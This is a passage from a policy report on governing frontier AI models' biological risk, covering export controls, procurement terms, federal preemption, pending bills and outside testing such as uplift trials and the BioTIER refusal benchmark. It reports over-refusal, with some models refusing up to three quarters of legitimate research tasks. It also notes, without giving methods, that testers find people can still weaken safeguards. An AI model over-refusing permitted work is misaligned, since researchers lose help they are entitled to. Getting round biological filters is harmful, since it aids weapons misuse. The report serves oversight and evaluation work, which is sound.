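If CAISI found that a public model was guiding novices towards a pathogen, Commerce would have a stronger legal argument than it had in June. According to Just Security, export law lets the department require a licence for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The regulations on biological weapons apply worldwide, not only to listed countries, and they restrict some support by Americans for foreign weapons work even when nothing crosses a border. The department would still have to show that ordinary chatbot use was connected to such work.

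Export controls are still poorly suited to preventing biological misuse, because they restrict foreigners, and an American who wanted to make a biological weapon would keep access to the model. The June order protected against American users only because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else. As developers improve their identity checks for verified access, a future order would leave more domestic users connected. It would still cut off foreign vaccine researchers, and perhaps some of the staff who maintain the developer's biological filters.

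The episode has made the voluntary route in Executive Order 14409 harder for companies to decline. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow it. On the day Commerce partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI said it did so at the government's request. It had good reason to agree, because its main competitor had just lost its best product for two weeks.

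This pressure can produce faster results than a statute. The Commerce Department removed a model in an evening and got a stronger filter in under three weeks, while the European Commission has so far sent questions about hacking incidents. But Anthropic learned what would satisfy the government only by negotiating with it, and other developers learned almost nothing. Anthropic supports a transparent statutory process, based on technical facts, that would let the government block unsafe releases. For biology, such a process would need a standard, set beforehand, for what a filter must stop and how reliably.

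### What government contracts could require

The government can also set such terms in advance through procurement, without a new statute. An agency that buys access to a model can write safety requirements into the contract, and the president can direct agencies to use common terms under the law that governs federal purchasing. The Trump administration did this for another purpose in a July 2025 executive order, which directed agencies to buy only language models that meet its principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and to put compliance terms in their contracts.

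Similar terms for biology could require a developer to:

- test each new model for biological uplift, including a version without safeguards, and give CAISSI the results before release
- let an outside auditor check its biological filters, as the White House Accord already recommends
- tell the government within a fixed number of days when a filter seriously fails or the company loosens it
- protect the model's weights to a stated standard

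The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for independent assessors borrows from FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, in which accredited outside firms examine a service and officials make the final decision. Assessments of biological access controls could work the same way. Agencies also have a new reason to ask for assurances, because in a memorandum of 5 June 2026 the president told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff while ensuring that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable.

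A supplier that broke the terms could lose the contract. If it had knowingly certified something false to get paid, it could also owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. Employees can bring such cases themselves and keep a share of the money. This gives a biologist who sees a faked test result a stronger incentive to report it than SB 53 does.

Contract terms would do the most good if they also covered the version of a model sold to the public, since a civil servant using the model inside an agency is unlikely to be a bioterrorist. It is less clear whether a contract could reach that far. Courts require such conditions to be connected to economical, efficient purchasing. Several federal appeals courts blocked Biden's rule that contractors' employees be vaccinated against COVID-19 because they thought it went beyond the president's power over purchasing. A requirement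 about the safety of the product is closer to a buyer's normal concerns than one about the health of the seller's staff, but a demand that a company change its service for every customer would invite the same challenge.

Government contract terms can influence companies that don't sell to the government. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) cites California's certification scheme for AI vendors as an example of how rules for state suppliers can shape what the wider market expects, and predicts that the voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409 could become a market expectation in a similar way. Insurers and large business customers might well ask for the same biological audit as the government. A developer with few federal sales could still decline the audit, and one that releases its model weights for free needs no contract.

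The government can also use its purchasing power to weaken safeguards. In February 2026 the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the company's limits on military uses of its models. An administration could also ask for fewer refusals in its contracts, and a biodefence agency might have good reasons to do so. Any contract terms on biological access would therefore need to separate a vetted government laboratory's access from the protections that apply to everyone else.

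## Congress and the future of the state laws

In the United States, almost all of frontier developers' binding duties on biological risk come from state law. Congress could override those duties with a federal statute, which is called preemption. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal statute prevails over a conflicting state law. Congress can state in the statute that it preempts state law. If it doesn't, a court may still find preemption, for example when a company cannot obey both laws.

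A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require higher pay. Suppose Congress required an outsider to test each developer's biological filters once a year. New York could require a test every quarter if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling, even if the filters kept failing between tests. A moratorium on state AI laws is a ceiling that would stop states from imposing their own duties without creating federal ones to replace them.

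Preemption would not affect the EU's AI Act, so Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would still have to assess biological risk and report to the European AI Office. But those reports are mostly confidential. Americans would lose their legal right to see a developer's framework and risk summaries, and safety staff would lose SB 53's whistleblower protections. A developer that stayed out of the European market might have no legal duties concerning biological risk.

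### From the moratorium to the litigation task force

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The moratorium would have blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act, neither of which was law yet. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the moratorium "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, and urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

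The margin of the vote to remove the moratorium exaggerates the support for state safety laws. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the push for the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed, and some of the moratorium's opponents were more worried about children and musicians than about weapons. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reported that by November, House Republican leaders were preparing another attempt and Trump had a draft order.

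Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself, since that power belongs to Congress and to agencies acting under authority from Congress. The order therefore relies on putting pressure on states. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and deny some federal broadband money to the states that have them. It also directed White House officials to draft a preemption bill that would spare state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own purchases of AI. The named exceptions did not include laws on catastrophic risk.

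The task force has to win in court under existing law, and its arguments against SB 53 are not especially strong. One is that a state may not regulate commerce across the whole country. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs whose meat is sold in the state, although nearly all of them live elsewhere. SB 53 similarly applies to companies that do business in California, wherever they train their models.

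The other main argument is that a state may not force a company to speak. xAI has made this argument against a different California law, which requires developers to disclose what is in their training data. A district court refused to block that law while the case continues, and California has asked a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, to uphold the refusal, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The appeal matters for biological access controls because SB 53 also works by compelling disclosure. A developer could argue that an assessment of catastrophic risk is an opinion, which courts protect more strongly than a list of facts. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument in 2024, when it blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handle hate speech and disinformation. The argument would be awkward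 for the leading AI developers, though, because they published such assessments voluntarily for years.

By May 2026, the Justice Department had taken a dispute over a state AI law to federal court, according to *The Framework Newsletter 05.05.2026* (Settra, 2026). Such litigation can remove one provision at a time, but only Congress can remove all such laws at once.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework asking it to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. The second request would matter most for biology, because a biological attack carried out with a chatbot's help would be such a crime. The framework also called for easier permits for data centres that generate their own power, as the policy blog stephenvantran (2026) describes. It proposed no biological safeguards for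 developers. If Congress had enacted it as written, the country's legal duties on biological risk, already weak, would have practically disappeared.

### A House draft that trades audits for a freeze

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years while imposing federal duties on the largest developers. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year.

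The draft would require these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, much as SB 53 does. The federal testing office, then called CAISI, would license independent organisations to audit the developers' compliance. An auditor could discover that a promised biological filter was switched off, which California currently has no routine way to find out. Developers would also have to report certain incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This would probably include catching a user about to release a pathogen, even if no one had been hurt yet, a case that California's and New York's incident rules do not cover.

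But the technical standards the office would oversee were voluntary. An auditor would mostly check whether a company followed its own framework, so a weak biological plan could still pass. States could not correct this during the three-year freeze. New York's new AI office might be unable to write rules on filter failures, and California might have to delay the mandatory standards it is now preparing.

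Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the draft with the state laws, including a frontier AI bill that Illinois had just passed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September, Obernolte and Trahan were promoting their comprehensive bill as the Frontier Act.

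### The Senate negotiators' duty of care

The Senate talks went further. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. He named biological and nuclear threats as its subject. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes terms that Reuters obtained from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

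A duty of care would change more for biological access controls than anything in SB 53. Under SB 53, California can penalise a developer for breaking its own promises, but a duty of care would also let officials argue that the promises were inadequate. They could argue, for instance, that a filter that missed one dangerous request in five was not a serious attempt to prevent an attack. New York's June 2025 bill contained a similar reasonableness test before the governor and legislature removed it. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were also considering whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that a company was taking reasonable steps. Such proof might include the full safeguards report that OpenAI keeps internal.

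The power to block a release would put the June 2026 action against Anthropic's Fable on a firmer legal basis. Unlike export controls, a statute could also keep a model from American users and let a judge review the government's reasons. But officials can block a biologically dangerous model only if someone has first tested it and shown them the results. The negotiators disagreed over who should run those tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test models. If the final bill left testing to the companies, the government would rely on evidence chosen by the company selling the model when deciding whether to block it.

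The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear how far the override would reach. A clause limited to state rules on releasing models might leave California's whistleblower protections and publication duties in place, while a clause covering any state law "related to" advanced AI could remove them. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the bill the most likely means of action that year but expected it to face difficulties.

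### Mandatory testing

Two other senators, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. In September they pressed for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Their bill would put the programme in the Department of Energy, which has an advantage in biology because its national laboratories already study weapons of mass destruction and can handle classified material.

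A separate bill would have given the government 45 days of access to a model before its release, but opponents blocked it in the autumn. That is 50% longer than the maximum under Trump's voluntary scheme, and also longer than the 20 business days that the European code suggests for most tests. Testers would have enough time to attack a biological filter repeatedly and ask the developer to fix it, but probably not enough for a laboratory uplift trial, in which novices must learn techniques and wait for cultures to grow. Access would also achieve little if testers could only report a problem and not delay the release.

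Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed six principles on 7 October, intended to guide both legislation and executive action (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). They include mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). Continuous testing suits biological controls because a developer can loosen a filter months after launch, as Anthropic did to reduce false alarms on Claude Fable 5.

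Some developers now accept compulsory testing or a government veto. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. In June, Anthropic called for governments to be able to block risky models (Constantin, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, 2026). In October, however, Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers a draft bill that would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons (Tech Times UK, *Anthropic's AI Bill*, 2026).

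The word "imminent" could cause trouble in biology because a weapons project may take months of laboratory work after the model has given its most useful advice. An official who had to wait until an attack was close might act too late for the model's developer to help prevent it. The limit has a reasonable purpose, since it might prevent another order like the one against Fable. A better limit would require evidence that the model has a serious ability its safeguards do not contain, whether or not the government knows of a plot.

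### Hazard levels set by the government

Most of these proposals leave open how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger biological safeguards. The unsigned *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which circulated in Washington in November, would give that decision to the government. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would set a common scale of hazard levels and the safeguards required at each. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish it within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the companies, with full access to models and facilities, and check whether the safeguards matched the hazard.

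This would be the largest change for biological access controls, because a common scale would replace each developer's own thresholds. A model able to guide a novice through making a known weapon would have the same hazard level at every company. A developer could no longer defend a weak filter by redefining "significant" help or by pointing to a rival with a weaker one. Examiners could also see the version of a model without safeguards while it was still in development.

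The proposal is based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for pathogens. The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory handles a known virus whose properties change slowly, whereas an AI model can become more dangerous when someone gives it a better prompt or a new tool. The agencies would therefore have to revise the tests often and keep some of them secret.

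Six months is a short time to write such a scale. In a June critique of OpenAI's federal blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that its main requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist, and the same objection applies here. Biology may be the easiest place to start, since developers have already converged on a novice threshold and have several years of test results. The agencies could publish a provisional biological level first and address loss of control later.

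The document is also less clear about punishment than about inspection. It describes civil liability and penalties in its passage on military and intelligence AI, so it is uncertain what would happen to a company that ignored an examiner's finding about a public chatbot. It doesn't mention preemption. If Congress enacted the plan without a preemption clause, the state laws would probably survive wherever a company could comply with both state and federal law, and SB 53 would continue to give the public information that federal examiners might keep secret.

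### Whether states should be able to go further

Developers have long argued that differing state rules are costly and confusing. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, Londono (2026) similarly argues that a federal framework must be a single preemptive statute because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

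The complaint that developers must follow differing state laws is weak when applied to the present ones. A developer can satisfy both California and New York by following the stricter rule on each point, such as New York's deadline for reporting an incident, and can publish one framework for all fifty states.

The argument that state laws conflict is stronger as a prediction than as a description of current law. If one state required developers to keep biology conversations for two years so that investigators could trace an attack, and another required deletion after 30 days to protect privacy, no company could obey both for the same conversation. Developers also train a model's refusals once for the whole country, so the strictest state could in practice decide how much help a vaccine researcher in Texas receives. These are good reasons for a uniform federal rule on data retention and on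 what filters must block, but not for cancelling state duties to disclose tests or state protections for employees who report danger.

Safety groups want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to add to both. They wrote that Congress should not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". Recent history supports their concern, as federal policy on biological testing changed on the first day of Trump's second term. An administration that disliked a federal standard could stop enforcing it, but a state attorney general could still act if federal law were only a minimum.

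The best reply is that the federal government knows far more about biological weapons than any state does. California cannot easily judge a test that depends on classified knowledge of pathogens, and fifty states writing such tests would add little safety. Insisting on a floor could also leave the country with no federal standard, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and many Republicans will support new duties only in return for preemption.

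A federal ceiling, which would bar states from setting stricter rules than Congress does, would probably improve biological safety if it came with government-set hazard levels and examiners with access to the models, since no state law contains either. It would not be worth accepting if Congress added only another duty to publish a framework, because states would lose the chance to require more. A narrower ceiling would avoid much of the conflict. Congress could reserve the technical standard for biological tests and filters to the federal government while allowing states to enforce that standard, protect whistleblowers and require public disclosure.

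### The position in December 2026

Congress had made none of these choices by early December. In September, according to Solender, House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess running past the November elections. Johnson also warned against smothering American innovation. The same week, Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a "hoax". Two weeks later, he signed the voluntary White House Accord.

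Developers have continued to lobby for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a November essay by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes principles for a federal law and argues that a model's usefulness for building a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and tests. Any bill the current Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced. New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect two days earlier, on 1 January.

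## Outside testing of biological safeguards

Several of the bills before Congress would require testing of frontier models, but different kinds of test measure different things. Benchmarks measure how well a model answers questions. Controlled uplift trials measure what a person can do with the model's help. Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, measures how well the safeguards hold when someone tries to get past them. A model might answer virology questions better than most virologists, give a novice little help in the laboratory, and have a filter that fails half the time. If a law doesn't specify what to measure, a developer can comply by running whichever test is cheapest.

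### What a model knows

The Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark from SecureBio, has 322 questions, many of them about why a laboratory experiment went wrong. A model gets credit for a question only if it picks out every correct statement. Specialists answer the same questions without AI for comparison. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A year later, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52%, higher than every specialist who had taken the test, though specialists often answer only some of the questions.

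Other benchmarks test whether a model can do a task, not just answer questions about it. ABC-Bench gives a model software tools and asks it to complete computer-based steps in assembling viral DNA. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that leading models matched or outperformed biologists with doctorates on the well-documented procedures.

SecureBio combines such results into a single score for each model, the Bio Capabilities Index, and publishes the scores on a dashboard that covers nine companies and more than three years of models. Scores have clearly risen over time, but some newer models score below older ones from the same family because they refuse risky questions, and the index counts refusals as failures. A lower score can therefore mean that a model is safer rather than less knowledgeable. Anyone who read the index purely as a measure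 of knowledge would underestimate what a thief could get from such a model's weights.

SecureBio also publishes scores based only on the questions a model answers, but those questions may not be typical of the whole test. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions in a SecureBio test on especially dangerous human pathogens, so its score of this kind is based on less than a tenth of the test. Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse would be better, but only the developer can supply one.

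A perfect score also would not show that a novice could use the knowledge, because specialists write the questions in technical language and a beginner might never think to ask them.

### What a person can do with its help

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports an uplift trial in which novices solved biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between several leading models and the internet alone. Another 47 people, with scientific and programming backgrounds, worked on longer coding tasks, each with either the models or only the internet.

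Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, and they outperformed specialists on three of the four tests that had a specialist score. Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were not using the models to their full ability. However, the written part depends on only ten people, and the tasks were benchmark questions, which models are unusually good at, and did not involve laboratory work such as keeping a cell culture alive.

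Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest trial so far in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. One group had the internet and leading models with the safety filters switched off, and the other had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They received goals and equipment but no protocols.

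The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), which is no meaningful difference. Participants with models were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In cell culture, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical one by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

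The trial is only partly reassuring. About 19% of one group and 40% of the other were expected to finish, but so few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one. The participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made the work harder. On the other hand, they were paid volunteers, so the trial can't show whether models lead more people to attempt such work. That matters because a small increase in each person's chance of success is more dangerous if many more people try.

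The two studies used models of roughly the same generation, so the difference between a fourfold gain on computer-based tasks and no clear gain in the laboratory probably reflects how much of biology is manual skill. This supports the sceptics' view that benchmark scores exaggerate the danger, at least for mid-2025 models. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models.

Slow results are a problem for any law that relies on uplift trials. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a worse case, raised at a meeting of experts in June 2025, in which research then shaping policy had been published in 2024 and used models from 2022. A regulator could not reasonably demand an eight-week trial before every release, but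 it could require one each year on a leading model and use the result to check whether faster benchmarks still predict results in real laboratories.

### How well the safeguards hold

Safeguards are the hardest of the three to measure and matter most for a mandate on access controls. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, warns that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models.

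A simple starting point is to ask many models the same questions and count the refusals. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026), a test developed at SecureBio, does this with 542 requests written by 15 specialists. A model should refuse 398 of them from an ordinary user: 249 on the most dangerous topics and 149 on sensitive research that a vetted scientist might need. It should answer the other 144, which are harmless, although some come close to dangerous subjects. The researchers put every request to each of 52 models ten times.

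Models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the requests they should have refused. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, but it also refused almost a quarter of the harmless requests. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless requests. The best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous requests.

Refusal rates also varied widely among Anthropic's models. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41% and Claude Sonnet 4 only 28%, because Anthropic concentrates its safeguards on its most capable models. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's September disclosure ended up using these same two models. Anthropic's approach is defensible as long as its weaker models really are too weak to help much, which has to be measured with benchmarks and uplift trials rather than a refusal test.

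Marshall and colleagues also found that most of the 52 models answered every request on one dangerous subject, which the paper does not name. A developer that tests only its own models might never learn that it shares a weakness with the rest of the industry.

In July 2026 the researchers repeated the test on four models they had first tested about two months earlier. The table shows the share of dangerous requests each model refused.

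| Model | May 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

Google appears to have added a filter to Gemini, since almost all of the model's refusals in July came from one and none did in May. Gemini still answered harmless questions as before, so the better protection did not make it less useful. The declines for GPT-5.5 and Grok are more worrying. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* treats all these changes as evidence that companies adjust their safeguards after release, which a single test before launch would miss. Anyone with ordinary access and a copy of the questions can repeat BioTIER, so a regulator could use it as an inexpensive way to detect declines, and ask a company to explain a drop of 15 percentage points.

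BioTIER records whether a model answered, not whether the answer was correct or useful, so a confident mistake counts the same as expert advice. It tests only single requests in English, without any techniques for getting around the safeguards.

BioTIER's requests also state fairly openly what the user wants. Wintermute (2026) describes a test with 46 tasks that look like real research but conceal a biological hazard, and 61 legitimate analyses from published work. Across 16 setups, models refused between 1% and 62% of the hazardous tasks and between 7% and 74% of the legitimate ones. Many refused legitimate tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. A good BioTIER score therefore does not show that a model would recognise a dangerous project presented as ordinary science, such as the orthopoxvirus grant application that Anthropic's filters let through.

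Outside testers, including SecureBio, have generally found that current safeguards make dangerous help harder to get but that people can still weaken them.

### Outside evaluators under the European code

The EU's code of practice is the only instrument in force that requires outsiders to test models. Under Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. The evaluators must have the expertise that the code expects of all testers, keep information secure, and agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. The signatory must give them adequate access, information, time and resources, and may not store or analyse what they type into the model without their permission. This last rule is useful in biology because a developer that could see the test questions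 might train its model to refuse those particular ones.

Two exemptions let a company avoid outside testing. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which must have been through the code's full risk assessment or been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. The new model must not create a materially different risk scenario or score higher than the reference model on up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless increases. It must also have no known differences, including in its safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

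The exemption is reasonable for a small model that is plainly weaker than one already on sale. Companies could easily misuse it if they could rely on raw benchmark scores, because a more knowledgeable model that refuses more questions can score below its predecessor. The code guards against this by requiring that testers have the support to find and fix refusals that artificially lower a score. The condition about safeguards should also stop a company from exempting a cheaper model whose filters are much weaker than the reference model's.

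The larger weakness is that an older model can serve as a reference even if it never had an outside biological test. If the company later has reason to think the reference is unsafe, it has six months to find another or carry out the assessments it skipped, and a dangerous model could remain on sale during that time.

The second exemption applies when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If the search fails, it may continue without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code doesn't specify how large that allowance should be. A company that offered too little pay or unattractive terms might find no evaluator and still release its model on time. The AI Office could object that the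 search was not serious. But a rule that delayed the release, or let the AI Office appoint an evaluator, would give the company a stronger reason to search properly.

SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for outside testing from 2 to 9 April 2026, and three of its specialists spent about 22 hours questioning the model. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, but SecureBio brought benchmarks it had already built, and the Commission could not yet enforce the rules.

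The type of access limited SecureBio's evaluation more than the time available did. OpenAI had switched off the biological filters but left the model's own refusals in place. On one protein-design benchmark, the model refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability. With the filters off, SecureBio also could not tell how well the public version would block dangerous requests. A thorough evaluation needs access to both a version without safeguards, to measure the model's ability, and the finished product, to measure how well the safeguards work.

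The Commission has begun to acquire its own tests. A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI, which includes SecureBio, won a three-year contract to help the Commission monitor CBRN risks. SecureBio will supply existing biological tests, develop new ones for threats that current tests do not cover, and compare models with human experts. This should help the AI Office's small evaluation unit.

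### Who would test models in the United States

No American instrument requires outside biological tests. A developer can satisfy the California and New York disclosure rules by reporting that it used no outside assessors, and the White House Accord's outside audit is voluntary.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research and development centres, such as MITRE and the Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to check the government's hacking assessments. These independent organisations work mostly for government sponsors that restrict their outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. They already have secure buildings and staff who can handle classified material.

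The same model could work for biology, but with different centres, because the Federation chose its candidates for their experience in AI and computer security. The Energy Department's national laboratories are a more natural choice. The main drawback is that another assessor between the developer and the deciding agency could delay a release.

*The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, instead proposes a market of private auditors. The government would define the safety outcomes and license auditors to enforce them using federal technical standards. For example, a developer's filter might have to stop a given share of dangerous requests, but the developer could choose how. Auditors could update their methods faster than an agency could rewrite a regulation. But if developers choose their own auditors, they may prefer lenient ones, so the government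 would need to recheck some of the results and withdraw licences from auditors who miss serious failures.

A 2026 Virginia law directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study whether "independent verification organizations" would be feasible, according to SecureBio. Under this milder approach, developers would volunteer their systems for expert checks against safety benchmarks, and systems that passed would receive a seal of approval. A seal could influence hospitals or universities that buy AI services, but it would not deter someone looking for a model with weak safeguards. Its value for biosecurity would depend on whether large customers, insurers or governments required it.

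SecureBio suggests that the federal government require independent biological tests of any model it buys or uses, and offer some protection from lawsuits to developers that submit to testing and fix the problems found. This protection would give companies a reason to look for problems they might prefer not to find. But if the tests were weak, a company could gain legal protection for a poor filter. Congress would have to limit the protection to risks that the tests covered.

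### Warning signs agreed in advance

These proposals cover who runs a test, but not what should happen after a bad result. Panjabi, formerly the top biosecurity official in Joe Biden's White House, argues that officials should decide this before an emergency. In 2023, H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi advised waiting, because officials had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people. His team compared data from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years and found no unusual rise in cases. The agreed trigger protected officials from both overreacting and missing a real emergency.

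Panjabi criticises the White House Accord for leaving companies to decide when a risk has become serious enough to act. He proposes three triggers for AI and biology, each with its own measure:

- A person without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert. This calls for independent evaluators to attack models before release.
- Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory. This calls for watermarks and tracing tools in biological design software.
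- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. This calls for wider screening by DNA suppliers, by laboratories that people can operate remotely, and of machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench.

The proposal's main strength is that its triggers concern what people can do in the physical world, so a model that answers a dangerous question would not set off any of them. An uplift trial like that of Hong and colleagues could supply evidence for the first and third triggers, though the 2025 result from Hong and colleagues would probably not have met either.

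The measures mostly detect or prevent the danger. Outside evaluators have to attack a model before anyone can know that it has crossed the first line, and a supplier can trace an AI-generated sequence only if the design software marked it beforehand. The plan still needs to require a response from the developer. For example, a law could require the developer to restrict advanced biology to vetted users within a fixed number of days if a trial showed that novices with a model completed the core tasks at twice the rate of novices without it. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but if officials set it in advance, the company could not redefine a serious risk after seeing the result.

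### Secrecy, shortages and conflicts of interest

Publishing a detailed biological test could show attackers which questions models answer too readily, and developers could train on the questions. Scale keeps DualChem's questions private for these reasons. They are good reasons to keep the questions secret, but not to hide that a company ran a test or what the overall result was. The Federation of American Scientists reports support among experts for publishing general findings while sharing sensitive details through protected channels. Marshall and colleagues did something similar by publishing refusal rates, withholding the name of the neglected subject, and giving the questions only to developers and vetted researchers.

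The industry accepts the principle too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes sorting biological test results into tiers for reporting. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts, some of them from frontier companies, on *STREAM*, a standard for describing chemical and biological tests in model reports. The standard covers what a test measures, how the company ran it, and how the results affected the company's decisions. A regulator could require all of this without making any dangerous test questions public.

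A shortage of evaluators is a more practical obstacle. Evaluators need to understand both pathogens and AI models, and some of the work requires security clearances. BioTIER alone took 15 specialists and three rounds of review. If every frontier developer had to find outside biologists before every release, the same few organisations would have to test most of the models, probably in a hurry.

Shared tests would ease the shortage of evaluators, since a benchmark takes months to write but can then be used on dozens of models. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, have started a working group on evaluation practice with experts from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. A legal duty to get outside testing would also create steady demand, giving universities and companies a reason to train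 more evaluators. The code weakens that incentive by exempting developers that look for an evaluator and can't find one, so the exemption should narrow as the number of evaluators grows.
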